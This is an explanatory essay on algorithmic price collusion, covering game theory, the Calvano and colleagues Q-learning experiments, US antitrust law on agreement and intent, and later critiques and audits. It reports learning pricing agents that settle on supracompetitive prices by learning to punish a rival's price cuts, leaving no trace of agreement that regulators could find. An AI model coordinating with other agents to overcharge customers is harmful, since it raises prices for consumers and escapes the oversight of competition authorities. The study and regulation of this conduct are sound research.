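# How learning agents come to collude on prices, and whether that counts as intent

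## Collusion, agreement and intent: the ideas needed

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing firms leave their pricing to software and the programs settle on prices higher than competition would produce. Economists, computer scientists and competition lawyers have written about it since the mid-2010s. Firms that fix a price and then use a program to keep to it are running an ordinary cartel. The hard case is when the programs arrive at high prices without anyone having planned it.

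Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, sets out that case with two online booksellers. The manager of one shop is unhappy with her margins and installs a program that experiments with pricing rules to find the most profitable one. She has little idea how it works or what rule it will end up using. The manager of the other shop has recently done the same, and neither knows about the other's program. Profits dip a little at first. Then prices and profits climb together, and each manager separately decides to keep the software. Although the managers have never spoken, customers are paying more, much as they would if the two had met and fixed the price.

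Whether anyone has done anything wrong depends on what "collusion", "agreement" and "intent" mean, and economists and lawyers use these words differently.

### A market with two prices

A very small market is enough to pin down the economic terms. Two firms sell the same product. In each period each firm sets either a low price or a high one, without seeing the other's choice, and they earn these profits:

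| | Firm B prices high | Firm B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A prices high** | 6 each | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
| **Firm A prices low** | A earns 9, B earns 1 | 4 each |

Suppose the firms meet only once. Firm A earns more with the low price whatever B does. If B prices high, A earns 9 rather than 6, and if B prices low, A earns 4 rather than 1. The same is true for B. So both price low and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both priced high. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing only its own price.

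The price at that resting point is the competitive price, which need not equal cost. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market for pricing programs in which a unit costs 1 to make and the competitive price is about 1.47. The price is above cost because the two products differ a little, so each seller keeps some customers even when it charges more. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. In the toy market this is the high price, since combined profit is 12 when both sellers charge it, 10 when one undercuts the other and 8 when both charge the low price. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

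To compare markets with different costs and customers, Calvano and colleagues rescale profit. Their measure, the profit gain, is

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled down, πᴺ the profit per firm at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit per firm at the monopoly price. Zero means full competition and 1 means the sellers do as well as a monopolist. In the toy market Δ is (average profit − 4) / 2. Two firms that both price high in half of all periods and both price low in the rest average 5, which gives 0.5. But two firms that take turns undercutting each other, earning 9 one period and 1 the next, also average 5 and also score 0.5. The profit gain measures how much extra money the sellers make. It carries no information about how they make it.

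### How a threat holds the high price up

Real sellers meet repeatedly, so they have future profits to consider as well as current ones. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit earned next period. A δ near 1 means that next period's profit counts almost as much as this period's.

Now suppose both firms follow a rule known as grim trigger: price high as long as both firms have always priced high, and after any low price, price low for ever. A firm that sticks to the rule earns

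6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6 / (1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts today collects 9 once and 4 in every later period:

9 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 9 + 4δ / (1 − δ).

Sticking to the high price is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 6 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 4δ, which simplifies to 5δ ≥ 3, or

δ ≥ (9 − 6) / (9 − 4) = 0.6.

At δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth 13 and keeping the high price is worth 12. At 0.6 both are worth 15, and at 0.9 keeping the high price is worth 60, against 45 for undercutting. The threat is also believable, because once the rival prices low for good, a firm does best by pricing low as well, which earns it 4 a period rather than 1.

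For a human shopkeeper who changes prices once a season, 0.6 might be a real hurdle. For software that reprices every few minutes the next period is so close that a sensible δ would sit just below 1. In a learning program, though, δ is also a number that a developer types in. (Calvano and colleagues used 0.95.)

The punishment does not have to last forever. Harrington works through a version in which the firms return to the high price after a fixed number of low-price periods. In the toy market, undercutting gains 3 immediately, and each period of punishment costs the undercutter 2 before discounting. One period of punishment is therefore never enough to deter undercutting, but two periods are enough if 2δ + 2δ² is at least 3, which requires a δ of at least about 0.82.

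Grim trigger and its milder variants are reward-punishment schemes, which keep prices high while the rival does the same and cut them after the rival undercuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, require that such a scheme respond to departures from a particular course of play and make those departures unprofitable. A price drop after an undercut is therefore not enough if the undercutter still earns more than it would have by keeping its price high.

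Such a scheme is hard to detect. When the threat works, nobody undercuts and nobody punishes, so an outsider sees only a steady high price.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Harrington's booksellers did not write grim trigger into their software. The programs in most of this research use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program repeats actions that have worked well and drops those that have not. The *action* is what the program does, here setting a low or a high price. The *reward* is the number it receives, here the period's profit. The *state* is the information it has before choosing, which in the simplest pricing experiments is the two firms' prices from last period. *Exploration* is trying an action that does not currently look best, to learn its effect. Q-learning, the method in the best-known experiments, keeps a table of the estimated long-run value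 of each action in each state and updates it from experience.

With two prices there are four possible states, so a complete pricing rule is a list of four choices, and only sixteen such lists exist. Pricing low in every state is competition, while pricing high if both programs priced high last time, and low otherwise, is grim trigger. The method favours one list over another only because of the profits that come back. Exploration makes learning harder because an experimental price cut looks the same to a rival as one made for gain, and each program is learning while the other keeps changing.

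Harrington reports an early experiment of this kind, which Calvano and colleagues ran in 2018 on a two-price market with somewhat different profits. The programs ended up competing in 18.3% of 1,000 simulations, each a million periods long. They used grim trigger in 9.2%, and in 43% they used a rule that punished an undercut for one period and then returned to the high price. Collusion took an average of 165,000 periods to emerge, or about 115 days if prices change every minute. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that in the fuller experiments that followed, nobody supplied the punishing rule to the programs or coded it into them.

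A pricing rule can look like a punishment without quite deterring undercutting. In that early experiment, undercutting gained a seller 0.5 at once, and one period of punishment cost it 0.5 a period later, which is worth 0.475 at a discount factor of 0.95. So the most common "punishment" fell just short of making undercutting unprofitable. The margin is tiny, though, and a program learning from noisy experience might never detect it.

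### What economists call collusion and what US law forbids

Harrington defines collusion as the use of reward-punishment strategies that produce supracompetitive prices. Calvano and colleagues use an older study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak to explain why the definition has to include the strategy as well as the high prices. The learning sellers in that study restricted output and so raised prices, but they restricted it even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past play, so that no threat could work. Such programs have probably just failed to learn what would be profitable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction between programs that learn to reciprocate and programs that reach high prices through statistical mistakes.

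The distinction matters, even though the customer pays the same either way, because the two kinds of high price behave differently. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that the high prices of programs without memory are fragile when sellers update at different times, while reward-punishment schemes hold up much better if each program can see its rival's current price. The definition still has gaps. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) mentions markets in which comparing prices takes shoppers some effort. Every firm in such a market may charge the monopoly price even in a one-off game, with no rewards or punishments.

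To identify collusion, economists look at what firms' strategies do, while US courts look at how the firms came to have those strategies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts treat all three as a single requirement, an agreement. Judges describe an agreement as a shared state of mind, using phrases such as "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

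Tacit collusion is when firms keep prices high by anticipating one another's reactions, without communication or agreement. Much of it meets Harrington's definition of collusion, but it is lawful in the United States. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court described it as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms in a concentrated market might share monopoly power.

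Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big US mobile carriers raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, typically from 5 cents, while their costs fell. Customers sued. Their best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his own company's latest increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". They lost because, as Posner (2015) wrote for the appeals court in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, they had confused express collusion, which is illegal, with tacit collusion, which is not. The same executive had also written that the other carriers were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow", which suggests that the carriers had not agreed to raise prices together.

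Posner defends the rule on practical grounds. If conditions pushed every seller in a market towards the same profitable price, and charging it were illegal, a court would have to say what sellers could charge instead, perhaps cost plus a reasonable return. Antitrust law would then become price regulation. Even a newcomer who matched the going price would be breaking the law. Stephen Breyer, whom Chassang and Ortner quote, thought it undesirable for sellers to price this way but saw no order that a court could enforce against it, because nobody can tell a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow disagrees and argues that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion.

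Breyer's point is strong for human managers, since a court cannot make them forget a rival's last price. It is weaker for software because a court could at least order a firm to stop giving that price to a program.

Harrington explains the rule as a response to a lack of evidence. A reward-punishment strategy exists in managers' minds, and prices alone seldom reveal it. Two petrol stations that raise prices together may be colluding, or both may be paying more for crude oil. Convicting on prices alone would catch too many innocent firms, so courts have come to look for signs that competitors communicated. In practice, such signs nearly always decide whether a case succeeds. (Lawyers call evidence that goes beyond parallel pricing a plus factor.) The statute does not require evidence of communication, and courts were once more willing to do without it. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld convictions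 of tobacco companies on mostly circumstantial evidence, including nearly identical prices from 1928 to 1940. Chassang and Ortner treat it as an open question whether judges care about communication for its own sake or only fear punishing the innocent. If their concern is wrongful conviction, better evidence of what a pricing program does might satisfy them.

### Grades of fault

Lawyers grade a person's state of mind. A manager who installs pricing software that ends up colluding with a rival's acts with *purpose* if she installed it to collude. She acts with *knowledge* if she had some other aim but was practically certain that it would collude. She is *reckless* if she was aware of a serious risk of collusion and went ahead without good reason. She is *negligent* if the risk never occurred to her but would have occurred to a reasonable person in her job. "Intent" usually covers only purpose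 and knowledge.

Harrington's booksellers had no intent in this sense. It would have been hard to call them even negligent in 2018, when Harrington could say only that such collusion had appeared in very simplified settings. A manager who buys the same software now, after years of published experiments, has a weaker defence against a charge of negligence.

A firm can intend to charge a supracompetitive price without agreeing to do so with a rival. If a manager raises her price in the hope that her rival will follow, and the rival does so without any communication between them, neither has broken section 1. Proof of one firm's bad purpose is therefore not enough to prove a violation. Intent matters more to whether prosecutors bring criminal charges, which they mostly reserve for clear and deliberate price-fixing. The standard of proof is also higher in criminal cases. Chassang and Ortner put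 the nominal civil standard at even odds, the standard civil plaintiffs face in practice at nearer two to one, and the criminal standard at roughly ten to one.

### Three questions that people run together

Under the economists' definition, whether the agents colluded depends on their strategies, so answering the question doesn't require deciding whether software has a mind. An experimenter with access to the trained programs can investigate by forcing one to cut its price, watching how the other responds, and calculating whether the cut was profitable. The answer can differ between training runs, even with the same code and market. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of more modern learning programs and found that in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where punishments did not protect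 the high prices, the programs typically missed a gain of a few hundredths of a percent by not cutting them. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty is access. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that what an authority can detect depends on whether it gets the code, price histories and training data, and that regulation determines how much of this it gets.

*Did the agents intend it?* Harrington separates this question from collusion, since one firm's conduct can cause another to price high without anyone meaning it to. He doubts that the software could form an agreement, citing the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer manipulating symbols by rule understands nothing. He adds that mutual understanding would also require each program to have some grasp of what the other was thinking. Searle has many critics, but even if his argument fails, Harrington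 thinks judges would not accept that two programs had reached an agreement. A table of sixteen possible rules gives judges little reason to accept this, though they may find the idea harder to dismiss when a program can explain its prices in English.

Harrington concludes that no person or firm intended the collusion in his booksellers example. The managers chose their software independently and did not foresee the result, so there was no meeting of minds. Gosselin, Jones and Martin, whom he quotes, reply that software is always the product of its programmers, who could have programmed it to obey the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that it did obey, because courts read the Act as forbidding agreements, and programs that coordinate only through their prices have not made one. Others focus on the people who choose the settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues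 for the thesis in its title and reviews experiments in which Q-learning sellers differ in how they explore. Collusion emerges in some of these experiments but is fragile in others. If the outcome depends on settings like these, it matters who chose them, what they had seen in testing, and why they kept the version they kept. These facts are part of a program's training history, which is the record of its objective, settings, data, saved versions and logs, and of its developers' choices. Whether a firm is legally responsible for what its software does when no employee intended it is a further question.

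In practice, these questions can have different answers. If two firms agree to install grim trigger, their programs collude without intending anything, but their managers intend the collusion. The programs of Harrington's booksellers also collude, but the managers did not intend it. In a third case, a manager might notice that her program prices high only because it never learned that undercutting is profitable, see that her rival's program has the same defect, and decide to leave things as they are. She understands why prices are high, but there is no collusion by the economists' definition.

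## Two Q-learning sellers that learned to keep prices high

Before 2020, several researchers had let learning programs compete in simulated markets and found high prices, but they had mostly recorded the prices without working out the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues did both in an experiment published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2020. They put two Q-learning programs in a textbook market, let them set prices until their behaviour settled, and then interfered with one to see how the other would respond. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same market and learning rule as its test bed.

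### How the table changes

A program's table has a row for every state and a column for every price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted profit from charging price a in state s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period the program changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

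Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the state the market has moved to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how far the entry being updated moves towards the new evidence. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. In that state, one program's table has 6.46 for charging 1.78 again and 6.48 for cutting to 1.62, so it cuts. (The table entries in this example are invented, but the profits follow from the experiment's demand formula.) The rival stays at 1.78. The cut earns 0.355, where another period at 1.78 would have earned 0.323. But the market is now in a new state, and suppose that the largest entry in its row is only 6.20, because price cuts have tended to bring prices down all round. The new evidence is worth 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.245, and the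 entry becomes

0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × 6.245 ≈ 6.445.

That is less than 6.46, so the next time both prices stand at 1.78, the program will keep its price unchanged unless it is exploring. Although the cut was profitable in the period when the program made it, the program is now less likely to repeat it. The formula contains no term for rivals or punishment, so any deterrent is in the low entries for the states that follow a price cut.

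A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will find the best policy if it explores enough. This is not guaranteed when two programs learn at once, so Calvano and colleagues had to run the programs and check what they had learned.

### The market and the runs

Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1], with μ = 0.25,

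which economists call logit demand. A smaller μ makes customers quicker to switch to the cheaper product. A unit costs 1, so profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding profits per seller as 0.223 and 0.337.

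The programs had none of this information. They chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the state was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 states and, with 15 prices for each, 3,375 table entries. At the start, each entry held what that price would earn against a rival pricing at random.

In period t each program explored with probability e^(−βt), picking any of the 15 prices at random. With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, it was still choosing at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and less than 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions settled before the limit of a billion periods. In the main experiment this took more than 1.5 million periods on average, according to the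 online appendix, or nearly three years at one price a minute, though prices began to rise much earlier.

They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, with 100 values of α and 100 of β.

### Closer to monopoly than to competition

In the main experiment, the average profit gain was 0.85. Each seller earned about 0.32 a period, over 40% more than under competition. Across all combinations of α and β, the profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 and tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and updated slowly. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original code into Python and found the same range.

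The sessions behind these averages varied considerably. The two sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, their prices were constant but different, and in the rest, prices moved in cycles, usually of two periods.

Because the researchers had both tables, they could calculate the best reply to each program's final rule. In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing their best replies in the states that came up. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2%, so a cleverer opponent would have gained little by exploiting them. In states that never came up in normal play, the programs fell short of the best reply by about 1.8% on average.

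### Forcing a price cut

Near-optimal play doesn't by itself show what kept the prices high, so Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test. They took a settled pair, made one program cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned rules. The average results below are for pairs that had settled at the most common shared price, 1.78.

In period 0 both sellers charge 1.78. In period 1 the researchers make one of them charge 1.62, which is close to the most profitable price for a single period. The rival has not seen the cut yet and stays at 1.78.

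In period 2 the rival drops its price by 13%, to about 1.54. The seller that cut lowers its price further, to about 1.56, even though its rival's last price was still 1.78. This makes sense only if its table already reflects the price war to come. At these prices it earns about 0.25. The cut had earned it 0.032 more than staying at 1.78 would have, and it loses more than twice that in this one period of punishment.

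Prices then climb back, and the punishment ends after about six periods on average. The price cut lowers the discounted profits of the seller that made it by about 3%, and it is unprofitable in 97% of these sessions. Across the whole main experiment, the share of unprofitable cuts is above 95% according to the article and 93.6% according to the appendix.

The response to a small cut is more revealing. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price from 1.78 to only 1.74, its rival still dropped to about 1.54, and the first seller followed it down to about 1.55. If the sellers were just drifting back to their earlier prices, we wouldn't expect prices to fall further first.

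The programs never learned grim trigger. With so much random exploration, one of them would soon have cut its price by accident and left both stuck at low prices. In 92% of sessions, the rules they did learn would return the pair to its usual prices from any of the 225 states. The punishments were also fairly mild, since prices stayed above 1.47 even during the price war. Across the settings for α and β, harsher punishment went with higher profit (correlation 0.76).

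### Sellers that cannot threaten

If the high prices came from a failure to learn, they should also appear when punishment cannot work. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering the discount factor δ, so that future punishment mattered less. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.16 at a δ of 0.35. It rose slightly at lower values, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. In a second test, they removed the programs' memory of past prices, and the profit gain was 0.185. Even these small figures are partly due to the list of 15 prices, which did not include the exact competitive price. Two sellers that settled on the next price up would already have a profit gain of about 0.12.

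This check is good evidence, but memory was not the only thing that changed. A program without memory has only 15 table entries to learn, so the researchers also gave it a higher learning rate and much less exploration, and it settled in about 5,000 periods.

The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the economists' sense. The programs priced almost competitively when competition was the only equilibrium. When they could punish undercutting, they did, in most cases severely enough to make it unprofitable. Nobody had told them to collude, they could not communicate, and they left "no trace whatever of concerted action", so a lawyer looking for an agreement between the two firms would find no evidence of one. The human decisions in the experiment concerned the objective, the learning rate, the exploration schedule, the memory and the starting entries.

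The coordination also depended on which programs had trained together. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners and switched exploration off, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Someone who briefly tested a program against a new partner might therefore see nothing wrong.

### Changing the market

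The researchers then varied the market and the programs. The table shows some results from Calvano and colleagues' appendix, including the share of sessions in which a forced price cut was unprofitable.

| Version | Profit gain | Price cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, two sellers | 0.85 | 94% |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 88% |
| Four sellers | 0.56 | 90% |
| Identical products | 0.77 | 88% |
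| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 | 84% |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 | 99% |
| One seller explores for twice as long | 0.77 | 88% |
| Memory of two periods | 0.57 | 44% |
| Third seller enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 43% |
| High starting entries, no random exploration | 0.98 | 95% |

The profit gain falls with three and four sellers partly because each entry in the table gets far fewer visits. A third seller increases the table from 3,375 entries to around 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000. When the researchers gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to 0.75. Unequal costs made less difference, and the profit gain was still 0.76 when one seller's unit cost was half the other's.

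The results for longer memory and for random entry are weaker than their profit gains suggest. The sellers still made well over half the possible extra profit, but in most sessions one of them could have gained by cutting its price. Punishment does not explain the high prices in those sessions, which probably result in large part from incomplete learning, since both changes make the Q-table far larger.

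The near-perfect collusion in the last row comes from the starting value that a developer chooses for the table's entries. If every entry starts far too high, any price the program tries does worse than its entry implied. That entry then falls, and the program moves on to another price, so it works through the whole table without any random exploration. If the entries start instead at what each price would earn against a rival that always charges the competitive price, the profit gain is 0.73, and neither choice of starting values looks like an instruction to collude.

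### Sellers that take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2020; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2021), Klein had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, since real shops rarely change their prices at the same instant. The sellers offered identical products and chose among seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth, with the monopoly price at one half. Each program saw only its rival's current price. That is enough to punish undercutting, because the undercutter's price is still in force when the other seller moves.

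Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them, the programs ended up earning profits above the competitive level, using rules that neither could improve on alone. In 241 of those 667, they reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down for a few periods and then jumped back, and the seller that had cut its price lost money overall.

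With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. Prices tended to fall step by step until one seller raised its price sharply and the decline began again. The same seller always made this costly increase, while the other benefited. Average prices were still above the competitive level, but the seller that kept raising its price could have done better with a different rule. Customers overpaid in both versions, but mainly the seven-price version fits the economists' definition of collusion.

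### Are the programs better at it than people?

Klein notes that his programs did no better than human players did in an earlier laboratory experiment on the same kind of market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares programs and people directly. In Werner's market, sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, paying at most 4, and sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. Werner recruited 313 participants, and those who set prices each played three repeated games.

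With two sellers, prices in the human markets averaged 2.14 in the first game and 2.84 in the third, while prices in the markets run by Q-learning programs averaged 3.97. With three sellers, the programs' prices averaged 2.26. People's prices rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, so experienced people kept prices about as high as the programs did.

Werner had chosen the programs as a sensible firm might, by scoring them on profit across all states and on how often they played a best reply. The 100 highest-scoring programs for two-seller markets all followed the same rule, called win-stay, lose-shift. They charged 4 if both sellers had just charged 4 or both had just charged 1, and otherwise charged 1. A firm that screened its software only on those two measures would have ended up with a program that punishes undercutting without looking for one.

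The rule was less successful against people. Prices averaged 2.61 in markets with one program and one person, not significantly different from the 2.48 average with two people. When one program faced two people, prices averaged 1.32, lower than the 1.86 average with three people, mostly because the two people failed to coordinate with the program.

One round of punishment makes undercutting less profitable than keeping the price high when there are two sellers, but not when there are three. In a two-seller market, a participant who stays at 4 earns 120 a round. One who charges 3 whenever the program charges 4, and 1 whenever it charges 1, alternates between earning 180 and 30, an average of 105. With three sellers, two of them programs, staying at 4 earns only 80 a round, while the same undercutting strategy earns 180 and 20 in turn, an average of 100. Werner estimates that 29% of participants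 used this strategy in each market, even though in the two-seller market it earned them less than staying at 4.

Programs don't always collude more readily than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger et al., 2026) compared Q-learning programs with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the two-price market described earlier. The programs tended to cooperate less than people did, especially when cooperation was risky.

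### A proof, and a dispute

In 2020 nobody could prove that such programs would learn to collude. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, including Calvano, later proved it for a simple case in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). Two sellers start by always pricing low, but their entries for pricing high start at optimistic values. As low prices keep earning low profits, the entry for pricing low sinks below the entry for pricing high, and both sellers switch. For a time they alternate between high and low prices. Then the entry for cutting a high price sinks as well, and they settle on win-stay, lose-shift.

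The proof requires that one period of punishment outweigh the gain from undercutting, and the two-price market used earlier to explain grim trigger doesn't meet that condition. The proof also assumes that both sellers share one table, so they always switch together except when exploring at random. Learning to collude is harder for two firms with separate programs, because one can switch without the other.

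The learning method also matters. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports that a table-based program trained by policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, did not reach a collusive outcome, whereas the 2020 rule reached one with the same table.

In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue that the programs in these experiments learn too slowly, and depend too much on both firms using the same algorithm and settings, to count as a practical case of autonomous collusion.

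## Did the Q-learning sellers learn a strategy or get stuck?

Two programs can keep prices high either because each has learned that the other will punish an undercut or because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable. Economists count only the first case as collusion, and Calvano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their Q-learning sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examine that experiment in detail and conclude that it gives competition authorities no reason for alarm. They object that the programs learn slowly, that the sellers need matching programs, and that a price war after a forced price cut need not be a punishment. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

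### Learning that takes too long

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the present value of its profits. The sellers needed more than 1.5 million periods to settle, or about 170 years at one price an hour. In the first 165 periods, a seller picks its price at random more than 164 times on average.

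The sellers still earn more than competitive profits during those periods, but only because of the prices they can choose from. Two sellers picking at random from the 15 prices would average a profit of 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition, which is a profit gain of about 0.50. If those prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than competitive pricing.

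The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a discount factor that the researchers chose. A firm that reprices daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7% a year has a discount factor of about 0.9999, so roughly the first 84,500 periods count. But raising the discount factor doesn't fix the experiment, because in a version with only two prices, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

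A firm could also train its program in a simulator, where early mistakes lose no money. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a program can learn what customers will pay only from real customers. A firm's sales records would supply some of that information, but the simulator would also need the rival's program, which the records don't contain.

Frick addressed the problem of speed with a newer method called soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with two neural networks. One estimates how profitable each price will be, and the other chooses prices. When the program learns something about a price of 1.78, its estimates for nearby prices change too, whereas a Q-learning table treats 1.74 and 1.78 as unrelated. Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each. At one price an hour, that is about six years, which is slow but not too long for a firm to wait.

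The sellers' average profit gain was only about 0.30, less than the 0.50 that random pricing earns in the Q-learning version of this market. Of the price cuts that Frick tested at the end of training, 36% were unprofitable. But 41% were unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so the percentage is weak evidence of learned punishment. The price paths are better evidence. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival cut its price for one period after the undercut, and then both sellers raised their prices again.

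Frick also mentions trying another modern method, proximal policy optimisation. It reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, faster than the other methods, but it did so by pricing high whatever the rival did, without any threat of retaliation.

### The same program, started together

In the 2020 experiment, both sellers start at the same time with the same learning rate, exploration schedule, price list and starting table. Building that table requires knowing the profit function, which the programs are not supposed to know. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

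That goes too far for some of the settings. The profit gain was still 0.77 when one seller explored for twice as long as the other, and den Boer and colleagues themselves expect moderate differences in learning rate and exploration to matter little. They are less sure about starting times. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, suggest that firms could train their programs separately and align only on general matters such as the type of algorithm, which they think is probably legal. Two firms that bought the same product from one vendor might align without communicating.

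A harder question is why a firm would choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a standard method that keeps a running score for each price and charges the higher-scoring prices more often. Exp3 has a limit on its regret, which here means how much more the seller would have earned by always charging the best single price against the same rival prices. The table shows the firm's profit gain at a discount factor of 0.9999, calculated from discounted profit over the periods counted.

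| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning, so the choice of software is a prisoner's dilemma. However, these results cover only the first 84,516 periods, and at the end of them the Q-learning program was still choosing over 70% of its prices at random. Because that program was still early in its training, the results are weak evidence of how Exp3 would do against the pricing rules of a trained pair of Q-learning programs.

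Den Boer and colleagues do think someone could build a practical colluding program. It would need one part that looks for a collusive price, another that competes, and a switch that chooses between them based on the current rival. They cite two such designs, both co-authored by den Boer, and suggest that authorities learn to look for this structure in code. A firm that deployed such a program could hardly claim that it didn't expect high prices.

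They also reject the word "autonomous", because anyone who studied the equations beforehand could have seen that the choice of memory, prices and exploration schedule made collusive equilibria available to the Q-learning sellers. This is a fair point about what a developer could foresee. But competitive pricing was available to the same programs, so the design alone does not explain why so many pairs ended up with high prices.

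### A price war that is not a threat

With 15 prices, there are far too many possible rules to list. Den Boer and colleagues therefore allowed only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, which leaves 16 rules per seller and 256 pairs of rules. They could then work out every equilibrium. There are three: both sellers always price low, both use grim trigger, or both use win-stay, lose-shift.

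The two collusive equilibria don't exist at the start of training. While a rival is pricing mostly at random, its prices barely depend on what the other seller did, so no threat can work. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of exploring falls below 0.52, and win-stay, lose-shift only once it falls below 0.29. The simulations reached these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods.

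The sellers can't learn to collude until late, when most pairs are already pricing low. To discover the benefits of high prices, both sellers have to try the high price in the same period. The chance of that is about 2% at period 12,308 and falls to less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% with both using grim trigger and 3.6% with both always pricing low. In the other 53%, the sellers were not in equilibrium, because at least one could have done better with a different rule. Yet across all runs, both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time. The win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger pairs can account for at most 43 or 44 of those 75 percentage points, so at least two-fifths of the joint high pricing came from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

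Such a pair can still pass a forced-deviation test. Suppose both sellers price high unless seller A alone priced low in the previous period, in which case both price low. If A is forced to cut its price, both price low in the next period and then return to the high price, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27.

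If B is forced to cut its price instead, A does nothing, and B could keep undercutting forever, earning 9% more than it does at the high price. Testing both sellers would reveal A's failure to respond. The example shows that the test can mislead, but not how often, and den Boer and colleagues say that many of the 15-price pairs may still be genuinely collusive.

The way the table fills up could also produce what looks like punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market, switched learning off and then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from a base of 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) call these price rises "invitations to collude",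 which the programs punish.

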